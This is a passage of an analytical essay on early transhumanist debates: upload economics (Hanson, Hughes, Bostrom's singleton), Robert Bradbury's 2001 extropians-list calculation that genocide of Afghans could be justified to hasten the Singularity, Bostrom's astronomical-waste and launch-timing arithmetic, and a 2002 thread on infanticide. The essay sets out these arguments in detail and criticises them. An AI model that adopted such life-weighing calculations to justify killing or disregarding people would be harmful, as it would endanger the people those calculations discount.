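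Hanson replied that he had mainly tried to forecast what would happen, not to recommend it. He explained that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated world, because it is the easiest to analyse, and then consider what various rules would change. He had written nothing about a ruling elite, and to the extent that he took sides, he sided with the uploads, who were poorer than the humans. Hughes found this defence hard to believe because Hanson had called his scenario a "dawn".

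Hanson was right that his paper does not mention an elite. Hughes mistook his prediction that wages would be low for approval of a world in which workers got no more. But the paper was more than a forecast, since Hanson called the scenario exciting, argued against delay and urged his readers to help speed up the technology.

Hughes wanted a basic income for everyone, and Hanson kept asking who would pay for it and who would receive it. People in this future could be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied many times or only a few, which makes eight groups. The uploads with the most copies have the lowest income per head, but they may be the richest if each family of copies counts as one person. Humans have far more money than any one copy, but need far more to stay alive. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you." He later conceded that deciding whether a million copies were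 one rich person or a million poor ones was a serious problem, and suggested a legislature with one house for personalities and another for bodies.

People still describe this forecast in opposite ways. In an exchange on Econlib, an economics website, Hanson and another writer agreed about future incomes but disagreed about whom to call human. Hanson expected most creatures descended from us to live near subsistence, while the few who were not robots might live well. The other writer restated this as humans continuing to live well above subsistence, vastly outnumbered by machines that earn barely enough to subsist. A later Econlib post (2016) criticised Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a world of emulated minds, for containing "vanishingly little" on biological humans, and blamed this on his assumption that the emulations are just as human as we are.

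Hanson and Hughes's disagreement about policy rested on a moral one. Hanson was inclined to give moral weight to creatures who might exist, and thought it good to create anyone whose life would be worth living. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so he was willing to limit how many uploads anyone could make. He also suggested laws reserving at least 30 per cent of an upload's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson's view has an awkward consequence for ordinary humans that he did not draw. In the illustration, the $10,000 that keeps one human alive for a year could run twenty uploads instead. Anyone who gives those possible lives full weight needs a further reason to spend the money on the human, such as a special duty to people who already exist.

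Both men thought that people who refused to upload would have a weaker claim to help, because they had turned down a cheaper way to live. Hanson said that nobody should be very confident in such opinions. Applying this argument to everyone who had not uploaded would be unfair, since Hanson had argued in 2000 that companies would run uploads at a profit well before most individuals could afford a method of uploading that left their brains intact.

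Hanson and Hughes moved somewhat closer on democratic control. Hanson denied being a libertarian and said he was open to regulation, but stressed how hard it would be to enforce. In his example, running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay them $1,000,000, or he can secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies are unlikely to complain. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer able to run an upload, in every country. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, which he favoured anyway, and that higher wages would mean fewer uploads. He apologised for his polemical tone and accepted Hanson's assurance that his purpose had been mainly academic, though he remained sceptical. Neither changed his mind about how much an economist should say about remedies.

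The science-fiction writer David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, thought Hughes had blamed the messenger. He then raised "hierarchies of worth" and called the belief that everyone has equal value an illusion that society still needs. He would consider rights for simulated people only after "our myriad cyber slaves" had saved the Earth and fed every child. That would deny them moral standing until they had done enough useful work, although whether they can suffer doesn't depend on how much work remains. Ordinary humans should also be wary of such a hierarchy, because they would rank below the uploads if it came to depend on ability or productivity.

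### All work and no fun

Hughes ended the debate by recommending Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, begun in 2001 and finished in 2004. Hanson had expected competition to remove the frills from uploads' lives, and Bostrom asked whether it might remove everything that made those lives valuable. According to Hughes's summary, Bostrom described two ways this could happen. People might hand over so much of their knowledge, memory and personality to outside services that only shallow "executive-modules" remained. Or minds that had discarded whatever gives life meaning might outcompete the rest, which Bostrom called "all work and no fun".

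Suppose two uploads do the same job, and one spends a tenth of its time on music and friends. Unless this makes it a better worker, the other can charge about a tenth less and still cover its costs. Hanson assumed that uploads would remain much like humans inside. Competition could then cut their leisure only so far, because humans tend to work badly without rest or company. He thought the upload era would end once people could substantially redesign minds, and that what came after was particularly hard to foresee. Bostrom's bleaker possibilities belong to this later period. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to his later book, includes the possibility that the successful minds would not be conscious.

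If that happened, the economy could be enormously productive but contain nobody who enjoyed it. This seems to me a decisive objection to measuring moral worth by market success, because a mind could outbid everyone else and have no welfare.

At least one member of SL4, Sebastian Hagen, did not mind the prospect. He did not understand why love, humour, art or friendship should be relevant to the value of human life, and he thought that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Michael Wilson quoted him in a reply of 1 October 2004 and asked what else human life consisted of. Wilson added that less efficient minds only take longer to do things, which hardly matters once somebody has dealt with the competition. Without that protection, Hagen's choice would put pressure on everyone who still wanted some fun, and Wilson saw this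 as an argument for Bostrom's remedy.

Bostrom called this remedy a "singleton", a single power strong enough to guide competition everywhere. It might do very little else, as long as nobody could escape its rules. It could be a democratic or despotic world government, a superintelligence, or even a moral code that everybody followed. Bostrom had considered banning the dangerous technologies, but thought everyone would lose too much by giving them up.

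Hughes considered the essay a step in the right direction, but he doubted that most people would want to live under a despot or a superintelligence, or would trust a moral code to stop those who broke it. He listed the loss of individual agency among the existential risks, or threats to humanity's whole future. Hanson's businessman with 10,000 secret copies suggests how closely such a power would have to watch people. Protecting the uploads' enjoyment of life would not feed humans who had no savings. The singleton would have to provide for them separately, perhaps through Hanson's tax or Hughes's basic income.

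## Trading present lives for a faster Singularity

In September 2001, members of the extropians list argued about whether it was permissible to kill some people so that others would live to see the Singularity. The dispute arose because many of them believed that the technology of a Singularity would end ageing and disease. If so, everyone who dies shortly before it arrives narrowly misses an indefinitely long life, and each day of delay adds to their number.

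Around 2000, some 150,000 people died every day. Over a year that comes to:

150,000 × 365 ≈ 55 million

Faster progress benefits people who would otherwise have died shortly before the technology arrived. Suppose a discovery brings the technology forward from 1 January 2025 to 1 July 2024. The roughly 27 million people who would have died in the second half of 2024 then live to use it, but nothing changes for anyone who dies before July. This holds only if the technology reaches everybody almost at once. If it took ten years to get from the laboratory to village clinics, the discovery might save far fewer people than a better way of distributing medicine.

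Most uses of this argument are harmless, such as giving people a reason to fund research or work on it themselves. But Robert Bradbury used it to put a value on the lives of people who might delay the Singularity.

### Bradbury's question

Bradbury used a rounded figure of 50 million deaths a year, which he said he and Yudkowsky had reached independently. In *TERRORISM*, posted on 15 September 2001, four days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Bradbury (2001) recalled a charity, the Hunger Project, saying that starvation kills as many people as a full jumbo jet hitting a mountain every hour. He wondered why it took a "dramatic" act to make anyone respond. In the same post he called "blind belief" unextropic and concluded that extropians should "celebrate the extinction of blind believers", but added that some blind belief might be turned into something productive.

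The next day he began a second thread, which asked in its title whether genocide was the logical solution to terrorism. Bradbury expected artificial intelligence, uploading and the end of ageing within ten to thirty years. He thought the people of Afghanistan, whose government sheltered the group behind the attacks, were very unlikely to contribute to any of this, and that some of them might hold it up. He then compared the cost of a delay with the size of the population. If *D* people die each year and a population of *P* delays the Singularity by *t* years, the delay costs more lives than the population contains when:

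*t* × *D* > *P*

Bradbury put Afghanistan's population at 25 million, which equals six months of deaths at a rate of 50 million a year. If Afghans delayed the new era by six months or more, he wrote, "the value of their lives is negative". He wrote that a plan of genocide "seems justified" if somebody could make the case that they would cause such a delay.

He stressed the word "if" and offered no evidence that Afghanistan would delay anything by six months. Even with that evidence, he would still have needed to show that killing the population would recover the lost time, and that killing a person is no worse than failing to save one. He also blamed the delay on everyone in the country. If a few thousand armed men were causing it, his calculation would give at most a reason to stop them.

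Carlos Gonzalia, another member, asked which country would be next, since Iraq, peacekeeping in Serbia, food aid to Africa and loans to heavily indebted countries like his own all cost money. He also asked whether Bradbury meant to propose this as public policy, saying he wanted to buy his survival gear in time. Samantha Atkins wrote that the 50 million were dying of causes mostly unrelated to the Taliban, so wiping out such groups, even if it were possible, would barely speed up the technology that might save them. Her objection is damaging because it accepts Bradbury's way of counting and denies only that there was a gain to weigh against the loss.

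Michael Lorrey came closest to endorsing the post. He described practical immortality as the list's primary goal and any delay to it as a crime against that goal. He wrote that Bradbury's statement was "entirely justified" from a purely rational point of view, but only if the killing really did save the time. Lorrey guessed that Afghanistan had ten million people and that this many might die worldwide in six months or a year. The worldwide figure was actually reached in less than ten weeks, so by his method a ten-week delay would have been enough to justify killing everyone in the country.

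Lorrey compared the choice with building the Golden Gate Bridge, where the planners could spend more money or accept more fatal accidents. But the bridge workers had chosen the job, and the builders would have been glad if none of them had died. In Bradbury's plan, the deaths themselves are supposed to produce the benefit. Lorrey acknowledged at the end that people would still have to debate whether "sins of commission" are worse than sins of omission. He treated this as a question left over after the rational analysis, but the analysis had already assumed an answer to it.

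### The apology and the triage

Late on 16 September Bradbury apologised to those he "may have unduly upset". He said he had long wanted to reduce "Years of Potential Life Lost", a public health measure of how much longer people might have lived had they not died early. He conceded, in capitals, that his solution might contradict itself, because lives devoted to destroying other lives were unextropic, which made his own proposal unextropic "on face value". But he did not withdraw the question. He was shocked that members wanted such ideas kept off the list, and told them they could tear him to shreds but should never argue that his voice should not be heard.

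The measure he named fits his proposal badly. Afghanistan had a very young population, while many people who die in an ordinary year are old. By present life expectancies, killing 25 million Afghans would therefore destroy far more years of potential life than 25 million ordinary deaths. The losses are equal only if everyone who died would otherwise have lived indefinitely, so his comparison depended on the Singularity arriving as he hoped.

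On 17 September, in *MORALITY*, Bradbury (2001) apologised again and restated the question in terms of triage, which his dictionary defined as sorting the wounded into those who need help at once, those who can wait and those "beyond help". He asked whether significant fractions of humanity might be beyond help. He pointed out that courts, juries and fire commanders have to set values on lives, then did so himself. He valued the 5,000 lives lost in the attacks at $7.5 billion, based on $50,000 a year for thirty years for each person, and asked how many Afghan lives were worth that much.

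He left that question open, but his method largely determines the answer. If a typical Afghan earned a hypothetical $500 a year, one New York office worker would be worth a hundred Afghans. The calculation measures what people are paid, so it would rank the office worker just as far below a film star.

The comparison with triage is also weak. A field surgeon passes over a dying soldier because the soldier would die anyway and the surgeon's time will save somebody else. Most Afghans were not dying, and they were not asking for anything that Bradbury needed elsewhere. Triage also doesn't permit the surgeon to kill the soldier. Bradbury did have a reasonable point about indirect deaths. He expected the attacks to slow the world economy and divert money from fighting AIDS in Africa. The resulting deaths would be as real as the ones on television, but they are a reason to spend money on fighting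 AIDS in Africa.

### Sandberg on worth and later consequences

Within hours of the first message, Anders Sandberg had written, "Robert, this post was evil." He found two mistakes in it and thought the ethical one was more serious. Bradbury had assumed that a human life can have negative value, and had measured people by their usefulness for reaching the Singularity. Sandberg asked why anyone wanted a Singularity. He argued that transhumanists wanted to extend human potential because they thought human life in any form had value in itself, so destroying lives for the sake of progress would defeat its purpose.

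In a longer reply the next day, Sandberg argued that a person's practical value to a project can be negative, since people can obstruct it, but that their ethical value, which he called human dignity, is always positive, even in the most vile and destructive person. He held that one may stop such a person, but may kill them only when there is no other way. Bradbury had answered that the Afghans had already started the violence. Sandberg asked how oppressed Afghan women had started it, and said that on this principle he could kill Bradbury whenever an American murdered a Swede.

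The second mistake was to ignore the later consequences. Sandberg argued that once one government had committed a "practical genocide", others would find it easier to do the same, its enemies would fight more desperately, and other nations would arm themselves against a country that made unprovoked attacks. With technology advancing quickly, he expected the arms race to extend to nanotechnology and possibly destroy all life on Earth, so a plan to hasten the Singularity might well prevent it.

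Mark Walker, the philosopher who had helped to reorganise the World Transhumanist Association, took Sandberg to be saying that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences. Sandberg (2001), in *Das Elend des Transhumanismus*, replied that he could never stomach that kind of ethics. He also judged acts by their consequences, but he counted the distant ones. He argued that killing people who have not used force turns out so badly and so reliably in the long run that one can treat it as simply wrong. This makes his position more coherent than his first post suggested, and a little less absolute. His rule against killing 25 million people to save 50 million depends on his forecast of what happens in a world where people do such things. A belief in human dignity would not by itself forbid it, since the 50 million have dignity too.

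Sandberg also wrote that a transhumanism which used people as means would be "the ideological twin of fascism", with the Singularity in place of the national community. Walker answered that this was quite a stretch, because fascists sacrifice some people so that the rest can have a better life, whereas Bradbury wanted to sacrifice some so that more people would live at all. Walker described the difference correctly, but it would have been little comfort to the Afghans who were to be sacrificed. Sandberg's image of 25 million people treated "like a hill in the way" of a railway was better, because Bradbury's plan didn't use the Afghans even as means and only required that they be gone.

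Spike Jones, a list member, knew Bradbury as a kind and generous man who had once written to him privately to urge him to change his life and help starving children. Jones suggested reading the post in the spirit of *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire recommending that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Sandberg replied that he would like to believe this, but that plenty of people on the list did not seem averse to the reasoning. He asked Jones to imagine Swift's readers calling cannibalism an idea worth considering. Bradbury's later messages also suggest that Jones was wrong, because Bradbury had two good opportunities to say he had been joking and used both to defend the question.

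### Yudkowsky's rule and its exceptions

Bradbury had cited Yudkowsky's death count in support, but Yudkowsky rejected this use of it. People may be willing to give up their own lives, he wrote on 17 September, but "You don't get to decide whether to sacrifice SOMEONE ELSE'S life." He did not mention that this rule is hard to reconcile with *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he had revised five months earlier and which still described a Singularity fatal to everyone as a goal that all might share.

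He allowed exceptions to the rule. In theory, he would support a ground war to remove the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, even with many civilian casualties, because he believed that state-sponsored terrorism threatened the survival of the Earth. But he opposed the war then in preparation because he expected the American government to do something worse than useless, such as launch retaliatory air strikes. He argued that more people would suffer in the long run if tyrants could hide behind civilians, and wrote that his exception was not based on retaliation or even on saving the largest number of equally valued lives. He applied this reasoning to himself, saying that if the United States went the way of Nazi Germany, other countries would have to attack it even though he might be killed.

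Three days earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed a test for anyone making such judgements. Someone who would accept 100,000 Afghan civilian deaths to prevent the nuclear bombing of New York and Chicago must also accept 100,000 American civilian deaths for the same purpose. Bradbury's proposal does badly on this test because he did not suggest removing Americans, even though many of them opposed research that transhumanists wanted, and a large, rich country could presumably delay a Singularity far more than Afghanistan could.

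Walker replied that anyone who allows exceptions is weighing consequences, so Yudkowsky was on Bradbury's side of the philosophical question. That leaves out a common middle position, that killing the innocent is wrong even when it would save somewhat more lives, but acceptable when the whole world is at stake. Yudkowsky's exception required a threat to everyone's survival, which a six-month delay is not. He also regarded civilian deaths in his war as a terrible side effect. But the exception depends on somebody's judgement that the Earth is in danger, and people who want a war often reach that judgement easily.

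Yudkowsky later gave a reason for distrusting such judgements. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he wrote that evolution has in some cases shaped people to believe they are acting for the good of the group when they are serving themselves. If so, concluding that some atrocity would be best for everybody is a sign that one's reasoning has gone wrong.

### Walker on what nobody could know

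Walker first joked that if Bradbury's post set the movement back by even a few moments, it might be rational to "take you out", and asked where his calculator was. On 17 September he somewhat reluctantly defended the logic. He considered himself a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and agreed that people should sacrifice a certain number of lives today if they knew it would save many more tomorrow. He thought Bradbury had asked a real question.

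But Walker denied that anyone knew this or was ever likely to. The killing might start a global war, or the dead might include the person who would have made the breakthrough in AI. The Singularity might never happen, however hard people worked for it, and if it did, it might not save lives. Walker imagined a superintelligence deciding that humans were happiest as hunter-gatherers and should have no technology, much as people see no need to upload their goldfish. Given "our tremendous ignorance", he would not sacrifice millions of people.

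Ignorance alone does not settle what to do, since people often have to act on rough probabilities, but one can add his doubts to Bradbury's inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the killing really does bring the Singularity forward by *t* years and that the Singularity then saves everyone it should. Let *X* be the number of further deaths that the killing sets off. It saves lives on balance only if:

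*q* × *t* × *D* > *P* + *X*

Only the 25 million deaths on the right side of the calculation are certain. If *q* is a generous 10 per cent and nobody else dies as a result, the gain must reach five years for the two sides to balance. If a war then kills another 25 million, the gain must reach ten years, as long as Bradbury's shortest forecast for the entire wait.

Walker's reply works against anyone who wants to act on Bradbury's argument, but he concedes more than Sandberg or Yudkowsky did. By his reasoning, the Afghans are safe because nobody can do the calculation well enough. That offers no protection to someone who believes a superintelligence could do it, as Yudkowsky had believed in 1999.

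### Whether the Extropian Principles allowed it

Some members worried more about what the Extropian Principles implied than about Bradbury. Harvey Newstrom was disturbed by how often people linked the Principles with the sacrifice of innocents, benevolent dictatorship and censorship, none of which he thought followed from them. He also objected to posts claiming that the Principles were fine for academic discussion but no longer applied in wartime. He suggested ranking the Principles or adding a list of positions incompatible with them. Atkins wanted a clearer right to self-determination for all sentient beings.

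Bradbury (2001), in *AI's at risk from viral memes ??*, answered that he had only tried to derive a "corollary" that saving the greatest number of lives in the shortest time is extropic. Two days later, Finney (2001), in *Extropian Principles*, listed the seven Principles for the group, and none of them mentions this goal. Perpetual Progress might give Bradbury some support. Self-Direction, which demands respect for the freedom of others, counts heavily against him, and Finney thought that it and Open Society were the two Principles most relevant to the crisis. The Principles included no rule for resolving conflicts between them, so Bradbury was partly right to call them incomplete. Sandberg agreed that they were not a complete philosophical system and pointed out that they had never been presented as one.

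Finney traced the problem to the idea that the end justifies the means. Bradbury challenged him to give a reasonable argument that "how we get there" matters. He wrote that guilt and empathy need not survive into an advanced society, and that if the means had been unpleasant, people could delete them from their collective memory. This would spare the survivors some discomfort, but it would not undo the deaths, and the objection to the killing did not rest on how anyone would feel about it later. In the same message, Bradbury disputed that the victims were "innocents", though he allowed that one could reasonably call the children innocent.

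Smigrodzki (2001), in *Extropian principles*, rejected utilitarianism outright. He would not sacrifice large numbers of people today for "more or less nebulous benefits" in ten, fifty or a hundred years, and he thought moral principles mattered most when a war was about to begin, because lives are easily lost then. J. R. Molloy, a frequent contributor, dismissed moral principles as something combatants hide behind. Sandberg replied that people also do bad things in the name of democracy and freedom, but nobody concludes that either is worthless. Later that day Molloy wrote that if a democratic vote went against the transition, extropians should "conduct the singularity by other means".

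People also worried about the damage to the list. Ken Clements wrote on 18 September that he feared the thread had already destroyed the group without anyone noticing. He said he would go to Afghanistan as a human shield if his country ever adopted such a plan. He was replying to a passage in which Yudkowsky argued that the best defence was a quick rational refutation showing that the error was a general ethical one, not specific to transhumanism. Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice-president, was more forgiving. Many subscribers were young, technically trained and steeped in science fiction, where writers use radical plot devices freely, and he extended a personal "amnesty" to friends who had written foolish things that week.

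Yudkowsky was right that people have made this error for many other causes. But transhumanism supplied the unusually large numbers, and readers who were used to taking them seriously. In November Bradbury was still arguing with Sandberg, who had told him that people with "bad mental software" have rights too.

### A much larger sum

Two years after the thread, Bostrom published a paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* that began with a cost of delay beside which 50 million lives a year looked tiny. In 1998 he had told Yudkowsky that a postponement of a year or two might be worth it for safety, and he now gave the idea a general form. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted the people who could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom took from Bradbury's own work on Matrioshka brains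 an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for each star, and he allowed 10¹⁷ for a human mind. The number of simulated people who could live at one time is then:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also gave a cautious estimate that assumes no simulated minds and ten billion biological humans living around each star. Even then, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

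One might expect him to conclude that everything should give way to speed. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being and counts people who do not yet exist, he concluded almost the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. A late start loses only a sliver of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose the usable future lasts *T* years, with value accumulating at a steady rate. Raising the chance of reaching it by *r* is then worth a delay of about:

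*r* × *T*

Multiplying a billion years by one percentage point, or 0.01, gives Bostrom's figure of ten million years. He reduced the utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

By the same formula, a total utilitarian would accept at most a one-in-two-billion increase in the risk of human extinction to save Bradbury's six months, because half a year is one two-billionth of a billion years. If destroying a country raised the risk by more than that, the total utilitarian would count the trade as a loss, even before counting the dead. A very slight chance that Sandberg's forecast of an arms race in nanotechnology was right would be enough to make it a loss.

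### People now alive

Bradbury cared about people already alive who would die too soon, and Bostrom discussed a similar view. A "person-affecting" utilitarian has duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and does not count it as a loss if other possible people never exist. If nobody now alive could expect to see the age of space colonisation, extinction would be bad on this view because it would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom considered that a very important concern, like world poverty and disease, but not an overriding one.

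He thought it unreasonable, though, to put the chance of dramatic life extension in our time below about 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years could be worth an enormous amount to the people who had it. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore wants humanity to survive and present people to live long enough to benefit. Such a utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed, balancing the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

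By the figures of 2001, 50 million out of six billion people die each year, so about 0.8 per cent of those alive would die during a year's delay. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of universal death by more than about 0.8 percentage points, assuming that success would save everyone else. If Bradbury's plan gained six months, his own threshold, it would save 25 million people and kill 25 million. If it gained a full year, it would save 50 million and kill 25 million, but an increase of just over 0.4 percentage points in the risk of extinction would cancel that advantage, since 0.4 per cent of six billion is about 25 million.

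Bostrom returned to this view in a working paper more than twenty years later. By then about 170,000 people were dying each day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he estimates 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death for good. If the only choice is between launching at once and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when:

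(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom's more detailed models include the option of waiting while the machines become safer, and in many of them the best choice is to wait months or a few years. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. He also writes that the analysis implies no particular policy on its own, and he said in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unpersuaded by such caveats. In *Full speed ahead*, he read the paper as an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

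The surgery comparison obscures the issue Yudkowsky had raised in 2001. A heart patient consents to their own operation, whereas a few people would decide for everyone else whether to launch a superintelligence, including for those who would rather have their forty years. Even so, Bostrom's gamble treats people more equally than Bradbury's plan did, because everyone faces the danger and may benefit. Under Bradbury's plan, all the harm would have fallen on the Afghans, who would have been dead before any benefit arrived. A view that gives priority to people now alive gives the Afghans the same priority as anyone else, so it cannot justify killing them without the further claim that one may kill some existing people to save others.

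Total utilitarianism protects the Afghans less than it first appears to. It condemns Bradbury's plan as long as genocide makes extinction more likely. But Bostrom's cautious figure of 10²³ biological lives a century gives 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. Against that total, 25 million lives are so few that total utilitarianism would justify the killing if it lowered existential risk by more than 2.5 × 10⁻²³. Nobody could detect an effect of that size or tell whether it was positive or negative, and a fanatic could easily imagine one. Sandberg had told Jones that utilitarianism "can easily diverge when you take too many people" into account. Bostrom noted that ethical views which add something to utilitarianism may reach other conclusions, depending on what they add. A rule like Yudkowsky's, against deciding to sacrifice somebody else's life, is one such addition, and the Afghans would need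 such a rule whenever the number of future lives at stake grew large enough.

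## Whether children count as persons

A rule against sacrificing another person's life protects only those who count as persons. In May 2002, eight months after Bradbury's calculation about Afghanistan, members of the extropians list argued over whether very young children are persons. Some excluded infants because infants lack adult abilities, and a superintelligence could apply the same kind of standard to adults.

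### How the dispute began

On 1 May Emlyn O'Regan, a list member, reluctantly sided with the opponents of reproductive cloning because the technique was still unreliable. Lee Corbin replied that people had forgotten what freedom meant in the eighteenth century, when it covered anything that harmed no existing citizen. Finney objected that freedom applies to what people do alone or by agreement, whereas cloning creates someone "who is powerless to affect the decision". Yudkowsky asked whether a sentient being could count as a citizen even if it could not harm anybody. He wrote that "Children are people too", although few four-year-olds have any military or political power.

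Corbin answered that children were not citizens, meaning existing members of the economic community, and that the ability to do harm was irrelevant. He even praised cloning for "rescuing someone from non-existence", even if the child was deformed. This is a serious argument about creating people, since a cloned child who would otherwise not exist can't easily complain of being made worse off. But Corbin also applied his principle to what parents may do to a child who already exists, where that argument is irrelevant.

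Rafal Smigrodzki then asked whether Corbin would stand by while a neighbour drowned her five children in a bathtub, as Andrea Yates had done in Texas the year before. "No, you've got me there," Corbin wrote, though he said he would be assuming some kind of temporary insanity. He added in parentheses that he would argue another time that parents should have the legal freedom to kill their children up to a certain age. The next morning, Lorrey still thought that Corbin was only complaining about vague abuse laws and that everybody agreed killing one's children was wrong. By 9 May the argument had its own thread, "Infanticide and Extropy", and part of it continued under the title "Freedom and Infanticide".

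### Corbin on parents and the law

Corbin gave his fullest account on the evening of 3 May. He said he would first repeal every law on child abuse. Communities could then experiment with removing further prohibitions. In his own community, he might favour giving parents immunity for anything that happened to their children until the age of "say 5", when a ceremony would make the child a citizen.

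Corbin said that child abuse outraged him, but that most people fail to distinguish what is wrong from what the law should forbid. He did not say that killing a child was acceptable. Later that month he wrote an open letter to Gina Miller, a member who had protested about the discussion, telling her that everyone who had ever lived deserved to live. Finney (2002) found the letter "very strange" because it avoided her complaint. The letter is at least consistent with Corbin's other posts, which were mainly about when outsiders may use force.

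Corbin had several reasons for keeping outsiders away. He argued that all successful societies forbid robbery, because people produce less when their property isn't safe, but that few have had laws against child abuse. He also thought "abuse" so vague that officials could stretch it to cover almost anything. His third reason, which resembled Bradbury's argument about delay, was that laws against child labour and gruelling factory conditions would have held back the Industrial Revolution in England and greatly harmed later generations. He thought every step towards the Singularity probably spared people pain in the same way.

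The argument about factories applies at most to laws that slow production, which a law against killing toddlers does not do. The argument about robbery explains why certain laws survived, but Corbin himself accepted that one cannot infer what ought to be from what is. His complaint about vagueness is a better argument. Yudkowsky said that arguing a law does more harm than good is an honourable libertarian method. But Corbin seemed to think these laws were wrong in principle, and Yudkowsky asked why a third party may step in when someone tries to murder a neighbour but not when the victim is a child.

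Corbin admitted that murder is much easier to define than abuse. He wrote that it was hard to beat the simplicity of a law against one person murdering another, and that the need for precise laws "may be my undoing in this argument". He also approved of bystanders stepping in, at least in the cases that came to mind most quickly. He expected that, without a law, the horror felt by Yates's family, church and neighbours would be punishment enough. The prospect of being shunned might deter some parents, but others would not care, and shunning would come too late to save the child.

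Later that month, *Who decides?* (Corbin, 2002), a post about employment, defended a principle taken from the economist Thomas Sowell, that the people closest to a matter should decide it. Nobody is closer to an infant's death than the infant, but it cannot decide anything, so someone has to decide for it. A parent who wants it dead is a poor choice.

O'Regan (2002) called Corbin's position "a defacto might-makes-right argument". He asked who on the list would have been happy to be the legal property of their parents. He wrote that everybody is powerless at least once in life, and he thought the most important function of "a society of sentients" was to meet the reasonable interests of those who cannot meet them alone. He was writing about children, but his principle would also cover ordinary humans among posthumans.

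Yudkowsky had noticed a similar connection on the first day. Corbin already held that simulated people have no claim on whoever runs the simulation, so he could consistently say that children have no claim on their parents. Yudkowsky rejected both views, writing that "ontological location is irrelevant to morality". Under Corbin's view, if a superintelligence moved people into a simulated world, they would have no protection from that world's owner. Corbin replied only that he would be annoyed if he still had to type after being uploaded against his will.

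Parental power is hard to defend on the grounds that people own what they make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument, that people own themselves and therefore their genetic material, which gives them a provisional claim to a child made from it. But if every person owns themselves, then so does the child, at the latest when it becomes a person, and if being made by somebody else prevents self-ownership, the parents don't own themselves either.

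On 16 May Smigrodzki demanded a cut-off age. He asked whether it was one, four, twelve, eighteen or twenty-one, and what Corbin would do about people who insisted on owning their children until fifty, when, by Smigrodzki's account, a part of the brain important for ethical reasoning finishes developing. Corbin had suggested five, but only for his own community, and his case for leaving households alone gives other communities no reason to stop there. If five is right because children gradually acquire interests of their own, those interests should already limit what parents may do to a child of four. All legal ages are somewhat arbitrary, but a child just under the voting age only has to wait, whereas a child under Corbin's cut-off could be harmed by its parents in the meantime.

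### Reason's test

A poster who called himself Reason proposed a different way to exclude young children. He defined the average performers in a large group of people as human, along with anything that could pass a Turing test conducted by another human, which meant convincing the judge in a written conversation that it was a person. Most young children would fail, so by this definition they were not human. Reason wrote that "information processing of a particular manner and sophistication" makes us human.

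Newstrom said Reason's argument would have failed a freshman logic course because it started from a definition of personhood that excluded children and then concluded that they should be excluded. Reason admitted that he had not tried to be rigorous. He had wanted to show that every line between persons and non-persons is arbitrary, even one drawn with scientific-looking tools, and he cited Shinto as a tradition that draws the line broadly. By that reasoning, his own test is no better than a line drawn at birth.

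Samantha Atkins was uneasy about living near anyone who thought this way. Reason protested that he had said nothing about killing children. He pointed out that cats are property, yet most owners would sooner harm a neighbour than their cat. The comparison shows that a being with no standing of its own can be safe with someone who loves it, and that the law is needed mainly to protect it from people who don't.

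Still, transhumanists had a good reason to look for a standard based on the mind. Newstrom wrote that DNA makes us human, and YP Fun, another list member, suggested testing whether two individuals could in theory combine their DNA and have offspring. An upload has no DNA, so members who hoped to become uploads would no longer count as human under either standard. Yudkowsky replied, "Our minds make us human." He had also said that children are people, and the two views are compatible as long as an infant's mind is enough to make it a person.

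Reason (2002) made his best case on 25 May, when he argued that a transhuman society would contain many more kinds of mind than ours and would have to decide which of them mattered. If people refused to discuss this, he expected that clever cats would be disregarded as property, enslaved AIs would be destroyed by their owners after use, and humans would be made for particular jobs and then broken up for organs. He thought anyone who found the last case much more disturbing than the others had "some hard thinking to do". A standard based on minds could protect all three without requiring them to converse like an adult.

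### Birth and the premature baby

Phil Osborn, another member, asked the list to compare a normal adult with a carrot, then with a cat embryo, a human embryo, a foetus at three, six and nine months, and a newborn. He then compared the newborn with the signing gorilla Koko, a trained chimpanzee and a guide dog. Atkins answered that an adult has rights a child lacks, such as the vote, but that this is far from showing that a child has no right to be left alive. She wrote that the line was "wavery" before birth and clear afterwards.

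Osborn asked why a foetus with no right to life at six months should acquire one because a doctor delivers it and puts it in an incubator. Drawing the line at birth, as Atkins did, can put two infants of the same age and development on different sides. Osborn concluded that birth was merely a convenient place to draw the line.

Atkins accepted that birth was not "logically determining", but thought it a much stronger dividing line than any other and said people had to draw one somewhere. She also called the newborn an independent living creature and noted that after birth it need not strain the woman's health. This second point is better, because although birth may change little about the baby's mind, it lets other people keep the baby alive without using the mother's body. Once the baby is in an incubator, any right to life it has no longer conflicts with the woman's claim to control her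 own body. That explains why birth matters even if the baby is the same before and after, but not why the baby should have a right to life at all.

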